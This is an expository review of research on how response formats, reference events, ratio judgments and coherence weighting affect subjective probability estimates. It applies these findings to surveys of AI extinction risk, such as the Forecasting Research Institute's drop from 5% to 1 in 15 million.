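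If someone judges AI to be five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the true ratio is also below 10, that judgment falls in the range where judged ratios did worse. A comparison between AI and a very rare danger might fall in the range where they did better. Even in that range, the students' ratio of deaths from heart disease to deaths from smallpox vaccination was 25 times too low, and their ratio for stroke and botulism was nearly 1,000 times too low.

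The comparison isn't a clean test of the two formats. Different people did the two tasks, and those who estimated deaths had all the causes on one sheet and could adjust their answers to fit together. They also had the known figure for a reference event to help them, which makes their task quite different from giving a percentage for one event on its own.

Telling people about their errors did not help either. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 56 students 19 pairs of causes of death that an earlier group had badly misjudged, along with that group's average answers, and asked them to do better. About half the students also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. On the average pair, 54% of those who read it improved on the earlier answer, compared with 52% of those who didn't. A warning about bias at the top of a survey on AI risk would probably do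 little good.

### One death rate in four formats

In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked 158 people how deadly 20 maladies are for those who have them, varying only the form of the question. Each person answered in one of four formats, and the researchers converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 sufferers.

| Format, with influenza as the example | Cancer | Heart attack | Cancer to heart attack |
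|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100,000 people who have it, how many die? | 10,889 | 13,011 | 0.8 |
| 80 million people had it last year. How many died? | 10,475 | 3,666 | 2.9 |
| For each person who dies of it, how many have it and survive? | 160 | 131 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 people die of it in a year. How many have it and survive? | 21,749 | 27,477 | 0.8 |
| Public health statistics | 37,500 | 16,250 | 2.3 |

The highest estimate for cancer was 136 times the lowest, and the highest for heart attacks was 210 times the lowest. Depending on the format, a researcher could have concluded that the public greatly overestimates or greatly underestimates how deadly diseases are. The order of the 20 maladies varied far less between formats. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, and each format's correlation with the statistics was at least 0.82.

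The last column supports the idea that ratios change less than levels do when the format changes, since the ratio of cancer to heart attack varied by a factor of less than 4. Other pairs were less stable. Car accidents came out 11 times as deadly as pneumonia in the first format, but pneumonia came out 2.5 times as deadly as car accidents in the third. In the statistics, car accidents were 1.4 times as deadly as pneumonia. Even with rank correlations of 0.8, pairs like this can change places, including cancer and heart attack.

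Some of the instability may arise because the second and fourth formats gave people a figure that the others didn't. People judged influenza 22 times as deadly as measles when told how many die of each, but only a thirtieth as deadly when told how many catch each. A person who learns that 80 million Americans caught influenza last year may think of it as a nuisance and lower their estimate. But estimates for heart attacks still differed by a factor of 99 between the first and third formats, which gave no such figures.

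People did worst on the question about survivors for each death, which is the closest of the four to a ratio judgment because its answer is the odds against dying. Individual answers were typically wrong by a factor of 33, compared with 10 to 13 for the other formats, and people agreed much less. The average answer for cancer implied more than 600 survivors for every death, but the actual number was below two. Experts make the same kind of judgment when asked how many times as likely "no extinction" is as extinction by AI.

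In a second experiment with ten of the maladies, the researchers told people the correct answers and gave them a surprise recall test an hour later. People who had used the worst format now did about as well as the others, so they could evidently remember figures in that form even though they were poor at producing them.

### Newspapers, acquaintances and random error

Many people have blamed the errors on the news. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of their local newspaper and found that it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It reported no deaths from diabetes. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate less dramatic ones such as stroke and asthma.

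Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), tested this explanation in Germany. Their 45 students compared the same 106 pairs and chose correctly 71% of the time, much as the Americans had. How often German newspapers mentioned each cause predicted the students' choices poorly. The number of deaths that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted them much better.

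*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data along with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic causes too much attention in all three countries, but only the Americans of 1978 clearly overestimated those causes. Adding eight more sets of judgments made the overall result inconclusive, though it leaned slightly towards no effect. The analysis used ranks, so it shows that drama does not reliably change how people rank causes of death, but it can't rule out an effect on the size of their estimates.

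People may judge ordinary causes of death mostly from deaths among their acquaintances, but nobody has seen a case of human extinction. To judge that risk, they may have to rely on news, fiction and arguments, which would leave more room for the distortions they seem to resist when judging ordinary deaths.

Age may explain some of the errors. Young people know that car crashes kill more of their peers than diabetes does, and some students may have answered for their peers despite being told to consider everyone in the country. According to Andersson, Benjamin and Dougan reanalyzed the 1978 judgments, taking age groups into account, and could no longer reject the hypothesis that the judgments were unbiased. A follow-up study agreed, but *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects* (Armantier, 2006) challenged it. In Armantier's experiment, people overestimated rare risks and underestimated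 common ones even within their own age group, and answering one survey influenced their answers to the next. Armantier suggests this influence may explain why the follow-up study reached a different conclusion.

Hertwig and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the claim that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Random error alone can produce this pattern. Estimates for the rarest causes have little room to be too low and a lot of room to be too high, so they are too high on average. The pattern should then reverse if one groups causes by estimated deaths instead of actual deaths, because the causes that people *judge* to be rarest will include some that they have underestimated. In the German data, causes with low estimates did tend to be more common than people thought, and causes with high estimates less common. The reversal was not perfectly symmetrical,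 so random error may not be the whole explanation.

People's tendency to overestimate rare events doesn't justify lowering an expert's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe, though it is a common reason for assuming that the estimate is too high. An analyst correcting the estimate doesn't know how rare the event is, and among the German judgments, low estimates were more often too low. This doesn't mean that 5% is too low for AI, since extinction is not a typical entry on a list of causes of death.

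### Experts and events without statistics

The people in these studies were mostly students, and AI researchers may be better at thinking about numbers, but the evidence from one professional group is not encouraging. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared insurance underwriters, who assess such risks for a living, with university students. Both groups were quite good at ordering lethal events by likelihood, but they overestimated the probabilities and underestimated the ratios between them. The underwriters were slightly more accurate on several measures.

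Even people's success in ranking causes of death may not extend to AI. Most people have some experience of the common causes of death. The causes they ranked also differed enormously in frequency, with heart disease killing several hundred thousand times as many people as botulism. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, someone who knew only that botulism and lightning kill fewer people than cancer and accidents would achieve a high correlation with the statistics. The probabilities of catastrophe from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics could easily be within a factor of two of one another, and people often misordered even familiar causes of death that were that close.

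In 1978, the researchers suspected that the biases they had found would also affect judgments about new dangers that lacked statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste, and might even be stronger for them, but they had no data on this. They could detect the fiftyfold error about accidents only by comparing the judgments with death counts, which don't exist for extinction.

The Oregon experiment with two reference events is easier to repeat. A survey could tell a random half of AI researchers the yearly risk of dying in a car crash and the other half the yearly risk of being killed by lightning, then ask both halves to judge the same list of catastrophes. If one half's estimates were twice as high as the other's but both halves ranked the catastrophes in the same order, the result would match that of the Oregon students. If the order also differed, even the ranking of AI against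 other dangers would depend on the reference event.

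## Experiments comparing ratio judgments with direct probabilities

In the Oregon study of causes of death, ratios and direct estimates came from different people who had different information. Later experiments, most of them by a group around the psychologist David Budescu at Fordham University, compared the two formats on the same events, and ratios did better. But the people in those experiments judged complete lists of possible outcomes, mostly with moderate probabilities, so the result may not extend to AI catastrophe.

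### Sunny days and rising markets

In the first study in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair‐wise Comparisons*, Por and Budescu asked people for the probabilities of combinations of events, such as a sunny day on which the stock market rises. They also showed people two combinations at a time and asked which was more likely and by what ratio. In the second study, people first learned how often pairs of made-up events occurred and then gave both kinds of estimate. In both studies, probabilities calculated from the ratios were more accurate than direct ones. The differences were statistically significant but could still be small.

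The second study is the cleaner test because participants learned the frequencies in the experiment, so any errors had to come from memory or from turning an impression into a number. People's forecasts of the weather and the stock market can also differ because they know different things.

Some of the advantage may have come from arithmetic instead of better judgment. Sun or cloud can combine with a rising or falling market in four ways, and the four probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose someone's direct answers are 50%, 30%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 to make them add up to 100% gives 36%, 21%, 25% and 18%. Probabilities calculated from ratios are always scaled this way, so comparing them with raw direct answers favors the ratio method.

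Por (2013), in *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, also tried scaling people's direct answers and combining them to calculate other probabilities. Across four studies, the raw direct answers were generally the least consistent and least accurate of the estimates Por compared. An interviewer could therefore get some of the improvement without asking for ratios. The ratio format also averages more answers, since four combinations make six pairs.

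In the last of these studies, more people chose to review their answers when giving direct probabilities than when comparing pairs, but the extra attention did not make them more accurate. People who were poor with numbers did better with pairs. This is a good reason to try pairs in surveys of the public, but a weaker reason to try them in surveys of AI researchers, who work with numbers every day.

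### Answers that depend on the list

People's probabilities drift towards equal shares of however many possibilities the questioner lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suspect that people begin by giving every item on the list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model that adds the two influences together. A simple version is

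judged probability = w × belief + (1 − w) / K,

where K is the number of possibilities on the list and w is the weight that people give to their own belief. The table shows what happens to a belief of 0.5% if w is 0.9.

| Possibilities on the list | Equal share | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (AI causes extinction or it doesn't) | 50% | 5.45% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.45% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.45% |

A person who relies 90% on their own belief still gives an answer eleven times too high with the shortest list. The same pull would barely change a moderate probability, raising a belief of 40% to 41%.

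This may help explain why AI researchers in 2023 gave a higher mean probability for catastrophe on its own than for the worst of five outcomes, although the gap was much smaller in 2022.

Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were also susceptible. Letting people give a lowest and a highest probability doesn't remove the bias, since in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the ranges that inexperienced people gave also depended on the list.

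Probability judgments about continuous quantities are especially sensitive to how the range is divided, because it has no natural divisions. An interviewer who wants a distribution for the year in which machines overtake people has to divide the future into intervals, and two interviewers may do it differently. Fan (2019), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, had people compare every pair of intervals and say which was more likely to contain the answer and by how much. Fan first used a simulation to find good ways of dividing the range, then ran two experiments comparing this method with direct estimates under several divisions. The ratio-based estimates were more accurate and depended less on the division. They were also highly consistent, and participants liked the procedure.

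Comparing pairs may have helped because people don't have to divide 100% among everything on the list. But it can't remove the bias if people also judge ratios too close to 1, as the Oregon students did for large ratios. For example, someone might think that an AI catastrophe is equally likely to come from loss of control and from misuse. If those are the only two causes on the list, each gets 50%. If misuse is then split into three equally likely kinds, loss of control is three times as likely as each of them. Someone who reports the square root of every ratio would give 1.7 instead of 3, which lowers the share for loss of control to 37% even though their beliefs haven't changed.

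Another remedy, based on Clemen and Ulu's model, is to keep asking direct questions but use the differences between answers. Suppose the person from the table, who gives their own belief a weight of 0.9, believes that the probability of extinction is 2% from AI, 1% from nuclear war and 3% from either. They would answer 6.8% for AI, 5.9% for nuclear war and 7.7% for either. Their direct answer for nuclear war is almost six times the 1% they believe. Subtracting 6.8% from 7.7% gives 0.9 points, which is much closer, because both answers contain the same 5 points from equal shares and subtraction removes them. People round their answers too coarsely for this to work well with small risks. Someone who rounded those two answers to 5% and 10% would appear to believe in a 5% chance of extinction by nuclear war.

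### Making three numbers add up

An analyst can also repair incoherent answers after an interview. The usual method, coherentization, finds the set of numbers that obeys the rules of probability and lies closest to the original answers. Its measure of distance is

ι = √((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²),

where each p is an original answer and each y is its replacement.

Suppose an expert gives a probability of 4% for extinction by AI, 2% for extinction by nuclear war and 3% for extinction by either. If the two can't both happen, the third figure should be 6%, the sum of the first two, so it is 3 points too low. The smallest correction changes each figure by 1 point, giving 3%, 1% and 4%. The Euclidean distance between the original and corrected figures is √3, or about 1.7 points, and analysts use it to measure how incoherent the expert's probabilities were.

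In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) tested coherence weighting on both direct and ratio judgments, using forecasts and events with known distributions. The adjustment always improved accuracy.

That result is weaker than it sounds because it is partly a theorem. When the rules involve only addition and subtraction, moving the estimates to the nearest coherent set can never increase the total squared error. In the example, it cuts the error by exactly 3, whatever the truth is. If the true probabilities are 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.6%, the total falls from 21.6 to 18.6. The adjusted estimates are still six to ten times too high, and the one for extinction by either cause has moved further from the truth, from 3% to 4%.

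The method can also go badly wrong with tiny probabilities, because it measures distance in percentage points. Suppose an expert gives 0.5% for extinction by AI, 0.001% for extinction by an asteroid and 0.2% for either. The nearest coherent set is 0.35%, 0% and 0.35%, which makes extinction by an asteroid impossible even though the expert gave it a small chance. Measuring distance on a logarithmic scale would avoid this, but the guarantee about squared error would no longer apply.

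Fan and colleagues also found about the same degree of overconfidence in ratio judgments as in direct probabilities. People are overconfident if, for instance, only 75% of the events they consider 90% likely actually happen.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Besides repairing each person's answers, an analyst can give people whose answers are more coherent more influence on the group average. Fan and colleagues introduced a scheme in which the most coherent person gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. If three experts, from most to least coherent, give 2%, 6% and 12%, the weighted average is 4.9% and the simple average is 6.7%.

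More coherent people were more accurate in that experiment, so giving their judgments more weight could help. The benefit varied with the weighting scheme and the format, and was greater on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2024), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed two older sets of experiments to find out why weighting by coherence works. In the first set, from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013), 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In the second, 2,858 people used statistics about the genes of two imaginary turtle species to work out further probabilities. Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to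 21.4% in the first set and 38.0% in the second. Those are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting scheme, so an analyst choosing a scheme in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

Coherence helped for a different reason in each task. The turtle problems had exact solutions, which people reached if they combined the statistics according to the rules of probability. Nobody can work out from those rules who was the first man on the Moon, but a person who knows it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100%, and those answers are automatically coherent.

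Weighting worked better in the Moon task when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who were guessing forgot their earlier answers and contradicted them, while people who knew the facts didn't need to remember what they had answered. When the statements were close together, guessers could easily make their numbers add up. An AI survey that uses coherence to find its best-informed respondents should therefore scatter the related questions. Collins and colleagues list pairwise comparison among the methods that reduce incoherence, but a format that makes everybody more coherent also makes coherence less useful for telling who knows something.

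Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but far from the truth. Weighting schemes that strongly favoured coherent people gave these four a lot of influence, and large groups sometimes did worse than medium-sized ones because they were more likely to include one of them. People who are confident but wrong are just as hard to detect, because someone who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon will also give three coherent answers.

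Both explanations apply poorly to AI catastrophe, because there are no agreed statistics from which an expert could calculate the answer, and no expert knows it as a fact. A researcher who gives every catastrophe a probability of 0% is coherent and would get the highest weight, as would a consistent pessimist.

Coherence on other topics doesn't predict accuracy well either. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answers on a topic by that student's coherence on the other 59, accuracy improved only slightly if the related statements were far apart, and hardly at all if they were together. Weighting by coherence helped more in the turtle experiments, where both halves of the task used the same skill.

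These results still count against the older view that coherence and accuracy are unrelated. Collins and colleagues argue that the early studies behind that view had too few participants to detect a link. Those studies also let errors in opposite directions cancel when measuring coherence but not when measuring accuracy. The criticism is reasonable, though it doesn't explain why the Oregon students were most consistent about causes of death, the topic on which their ratios were least accurate. But that is a comparison between topics, and among people judging the same topic, the more coherent may still be better informed, even if everyone shares the same large error.

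### Coherence as a sign of a good forecaster

In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on Ho and colleagues' coherence questionnaire made more accurate forecasts. Their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured.

In an earlier conference poster by Ho and Budescu (2020), coherence had a correlation of −0.41 with forecasting error among 243 users of the forecasting website Good Judgment Open. That is high for a short test but accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy between people. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, Ho tried several ways of using such scores to combine forecasts. Among the methods based on personal ability, keeping only the most coherent forecasters worked best. Combining everyone's forecasts purely statistically was more accurate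 still, although the statistical methods were generally less stable.

Coherence may partly be a sign of general reasoning ability. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people, and later another 1,194, a battery of tests with 20 scores, one of them from the coherence questionnaire. Overall ability on the battery correlated at about −0.7 with forecasting error in both groups. For people of average or high ability, the recommended order of testing put the coherence questionnaire after quicker tests of numeracy, reflection and "denominator neglect", the habit of counting winning tickets and ignoring the total. Scores on the denominator neglect test alone correlated at more than 0.5 with accuracy.

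Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, found that sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence. Both skills would be useful for thinking about AI risk. But the test battery that Merkle and colleagues used predicted how well people forecast quantities in economics, politics and entertainment, and we can't tell from those forecasts whether the same people are good at judging one-in-a-thousand chances.

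AI forecasters show a similar pattern. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine AI agents on 1,430 questions with known outcomes. A reviewing model changed forecasts that did not fit together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades some European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The agents whose forecasts needed the smallest changes were generally the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The changes improved every agent's average accuracy, though five of the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

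The Russian example breaks no rule of probability. It looks wrong only to someone who knows that Austria is an unlikely target, so the reviewing model must have used knowledge of the world as well as logic. The correlation of 0.85 therefore partly reflects how well each agent agreed with a knowledgeable reviewer, which makes it weaker evidence about coherence in the strict sense.

FutureSearch suggests using the method for questions that will take decades to settle, because it doesn't require known outcomes, though FutureSearch's own questions took only weeks or months to settle. It also notes that an agent answering 50% to everything would be consistent but useless, so the individual forecasts have to be reasonable too. People disagree about which forecasts of AI catastrophe are reasonable.

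### From complete lists to a rare catastrophe

The joint-event experiments used complete sets of outcomes, which probably made the ratio format look better than it would for rare events. When the four answers about the weather and the market added up to 140%, scaling them to 100% reduced each one by more than a quarter. An expert who gives a 5% chance of extinction and a 97% chance of no extinction is also incoherent, but dividing by 1.02 only lowers the 5% to 4.9%, which barely helps if the true figure is 0.5%. For a rare event such as extinction, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the ratio between extinction and no extinction, which is very hard to judge.

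Ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimates of tiny risks, so a format could score best in a comparison because of its moderate probabilities, even if its estimates for rare events were a hundred times too high. In teaching slides on expert judgment, van Dorp recommends paired comparisons because people have no intuitive sense of probabilities around one in a million. This reasoning is plausible, but experiments with moderate probabilities don't test it.

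Most of the evidence that ratios are more accurate comes from a small, closely connected group. Por, Fan and Ho all wrote their dissertations at Fordham, and Budescu co-authored the main papers that followed. Budescu and Fan presented the method again at a conference in *Estimation of Subjective Probability Distributions with Ratio Judgments and Scaling (RJS) Methodology* (2020). Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the comparison between ratios and direct probabilities. The closest independent evidence is the Oregon study, in which neither format was consistently more accurate.

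Koczkodaj (1998) compared pairwise judgments with estimates "by eye" and argued that nobody could prove mathematically that pairwise judgments were better, because there is no general measure of subjective judgments. The case for ratios therefore has to rest on experiments with known answers, and so far those have mostly involved fairly common events.

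## Odds, reference events and response scales for very small chances

When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This survey is the closest thing to a test of response formats on AI catastrophe itself, but the institute changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

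### The same people, asked twice

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, who, according to Williams, came mostly from the UK and the US.

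These graduates first answered in percentages. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the follow-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities and asked again, this time having them fill in the X in "1 in X". The ten events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

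| Median answer | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", ten examples | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

A chance of 1 in 15 million is roughly the chance of getting 24 heads in a row. The two medians for human extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of about 870 (the square root of 750,000) or more.

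The answers are also inconsistent across dates. In the percentage format, the graduates' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In the second format, the estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 300 times lower, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

The ratio between the two medians hardly changed between formats. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction by AI in the first survey and twice as high in the second, as expected if the format changes the size of people's estimates but not the ratios between them. This is only weak evidence, though, because people who wanted to call both dangers negligible would have written similar, very large numbers for both, making the ratio close to 1 whatever they thought about AI. The ratio of two medians is also a poor guide to the ratios in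 individual answers.

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a separate survey of 395 people in the United States that also produced the 5% figure. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. These answers are fairly consistent, since a constant risk of 5% per century adds up to 23% over five centuries. The respondents were also fairly confident. The graduates' first answers may have seemed just as reasonable to them before they saw the examples.

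### What changed between the two surveys

The second survey replaced percentages with "1 in X" (often loosely called odds). It also added examples, some of them extremely rare events. Any of these changes could have lowered the estimates.

The 1-in-X format makes small chances easier to write. A chance of 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which few people would think of typing into a percentage box, whereas adding zeros to X is easy. But the percentage box can't be the whole explanation, because at least half of the graduates entered 0.001% or less for extinction by AI by 2030.

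A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that people associate percentages with election forecasts, where most chances lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" odds with lotteries. On this view, 0.1% sounds like a low estimate and "1 in 1,000" like a high one, so someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely would choose quite different numbers in the two formats.

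Research on how people read risks offers some support. In 2011, Stefania Pighin and colleagues described a "1-in-X" effect: a medical risk seems larger when written as 1 in 200 than as 5 in 1,000. If "1 in X" makes a chance feel larger, people need a bigger X to express the same feeling. But the effect is modest and was found in people reading numbers that somebody else chose, so it can hardly account for a 600,000-fold drop.

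Another participant in the discussion thought the examples mattered more than the format and offered to bet on it. There is some evidence for this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute repeated the survey without the smallest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have no feeling for small probabilities, or they may only have meant that the risk is very low. In the original version, however, both medians were below the newborn's chance of becoming president, so most people can't have simply copied that figure.

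Everyone answered in percentages first, which also complicates the comparison. People who get the same question a second time, now with a list of rare events, may take the list as a hint that their first answer was too high. The Oregon students' estimates of deaths differed only about twofold depending on which reference event they were given, but each student answered just once and saw only one figure.

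### An experiment that would separate the causes

Six randomly chosen groups would be enough to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. The table shows where the existing medians for human extinction belong.

| | No examples | Common events only | Common and rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Unknown | Unknown |
| "1 in X" | Unknown | Unknown | 1 in 15 million |

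Comparing the two rows within a column would show the effect of the format, and comparing the columns within a row would show the effect of the examples. Each person should answer in only one group, so that nobody can react to a change in format or examples.

A participant in the online discussion proposed a cheaper version with only two of these groups. One would see the rare events as percentages, with 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the newborn. The other would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6), two out of ten people sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the cause would be the rare examples, and if only the second did, it would be the format. If both groups gave intermediate estimates, the experiment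 would need the other four groups, because the format and the examples might reinforce each other.

### Examples that inform and examples that steer

Reference events can help people interpret very small chances. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with comparisons to other risks such as fatal car accidents. They concluded that people need fairly rich comparisons to judge differences between low probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

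An exchange in the interview shows how a comparison can help. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that deadly sting allergies are probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of about 1.4.

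Here the reference event raised the estimate, which counts against the idea that rare examples always lower answers. But this is one person's answer, and Karger said that nobody knew whether the method works on average. The comparison also worked because Rodriguez knew something about both dangers. Somebody comparing extinction by AI with lightning has much less knowledge to draw on, and may base more of the answer on the list itself.

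The reference events are therefore hard to choose. If the rarest event on the list has a chance of 1 in 100, it gives little help to people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million. If the list extends to 1 in 10 million, it suggests to people who would say 5% that the interviewer expects a smaller number. Interviewers could at least randomise the range of the list and publish the answers for each version.

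### Would experts move as far?

The survey matters most for expert estimates, since policymakers are more likely to rely on those. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these dangers and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

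The participant who had first drawn attention to the survey agreed but pointed out that "less" could still be a lot. Suppose the experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, both far smaller drops than the public's. The experts' median for extinction by AI would go from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The order of the two groups would reverse, with the superforecasters slightly more worried than the experts.

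The experts' views seem firm. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved either side. But if an expert writes 3% only to mean "a serious danger", arguments about AI may not change the number, while a different response scale would.

Superforecasters' skill with small numbers does not fully rule out an effect of format either. Their median for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they could give tiny estimates in a percentage box. But the public's median for the same question was also tiny, at 0.001%, and the public's estimates for 2100 still fell sharply in the other format.

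The tournament's participants had also seen reference numbers, in background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. These estimates may have told participants something useful about what other people thought, but they could also have pulled answers towards 5%, much as rare reference events may have pulled the public's answers down.

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how little we can learn from a probability, even when it comes from someone who follows the subject. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic and then put it at about 15%, three times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If Khan meant the number to express optimism, it would be wrong to classify her as more worried than most AI researchers.

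The institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters by September 2024, when the interview came out. A simple test would give each format to a random half of a panel. The existing evidence supports the employee's view that the format would change experts' answers less than the public's, but it doesn't support any estimate of how much less.

### Why neither answer is shown to be right

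The second answers may not be the public's real beliefs. People gave them after seeing more information, but that information was about coins, lightning and presidents, not AI or extinction. It could therefore only help people express a belief they already had, and many may not have had one.

Events can't soon show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is the better estimate, because there is only one civilisation to observe. If there were 60 comparable civilisations, each with a 5% chance of extinction, the chance that all of them survived would be under 5%, so their survival would be good evidence for a lower number. For humanity alone, a 5% risk spread evenly over the period from 2022 to 2100 gives a 99.7% chance of surviving the first four years, while a risk of 1 in 15 million makes survival practically certain. The four years since the survey therefore hardly favour either answer.

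Both answers look odd when extended over longer periods. At a constant 5% per 78 years, humanity would last about 1,500 years on average, which makes sense only if the present is far more dangerous than the past. At 1 in 15 million per 78 years, it would last more than a billion years, although a typical mammal species lasts around a million. The lower figure therefore implies that humanity is much safer than other mammals, even before counting any risk from new technology. This is a reason to doubt that the public's second median accurately estimates total extinction risk, but it doesn't show that the first is accurate, and it is only weak evidence about the part due to AI.

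Forecasters' accuracy on other questions also provides little evidence about which estimate of extinction risk is best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Members of the public who were more accurate on such questions tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak evidence that the public's 5% estimate was too high, but it doesn't establish whether a better estimate would be 0.5% or 1 in 15 million.

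### Scales that magnify small chances

An interviewer can also make very small probabilities easier to mark without giving any examples. On an ordinary metre-long line from 0% to 100%, 1 in a million lies a thousandth of a millimetre from the 0% end. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and colleagues therefore proposed a scale with a magnifying glass over the part between 0% and 1%.

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports that the magnifier reduced the number of people who answered 50%, but that Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues objected in 2005 that it created an artificial bias towards low probabilities. Enlarging one end of a scale suggests that the answer belongs there. The same objection applies to the institute's rare examples.

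A later version of the scale avoids this by using two steps. People first mark an ordinary line, and only those who choose something between 0% and 1% see that part enlarged. In a test of this version, fewer people answered 0%, and the answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behavior. But the two-step scale would not help much with the dispute about AI. Most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least 5%, so they would not see the enlarged part, and the scale could not show whether those who answered 5% meant a smaller chance.

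A logarithmic scale, on which each step divides the chance by ten, would give small probabilities as much room as large ones. If the line runs from certainty to 1 in 100 million, its midpoint is 1 in 10,000, whereas the midpoint of an ordinary line is 50%. If one unsure person marks the middle of the ordinary line and another marks the middle of the logarithmic one, their answers will differ by a factor of 5,000.

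Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared two visual scales with a blank box. They randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch residents to one of the three and asked everyone eighteen questions, nearly all about their health, such as how likely they were to die within ten years or catch flu. One group typed percentages into the box, and another clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. The third clicked on a line and then refined the answer in a window that magnified the half percentage point on either side of the click.

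With the blank box, 31% of answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, compared with 5% on either the plain line or the line with a magnifier. Part of this difference came from how answers were recorded. The computer logged clicks to two decimal places, so somebody aiming for the middle could easily hit 50.37%. After rounding to whole numbers, the share was 32% with the box, 15% with the plain line and 20% with the magnifier. The lines still changed how people answered, especially those less comfortable with numbers.

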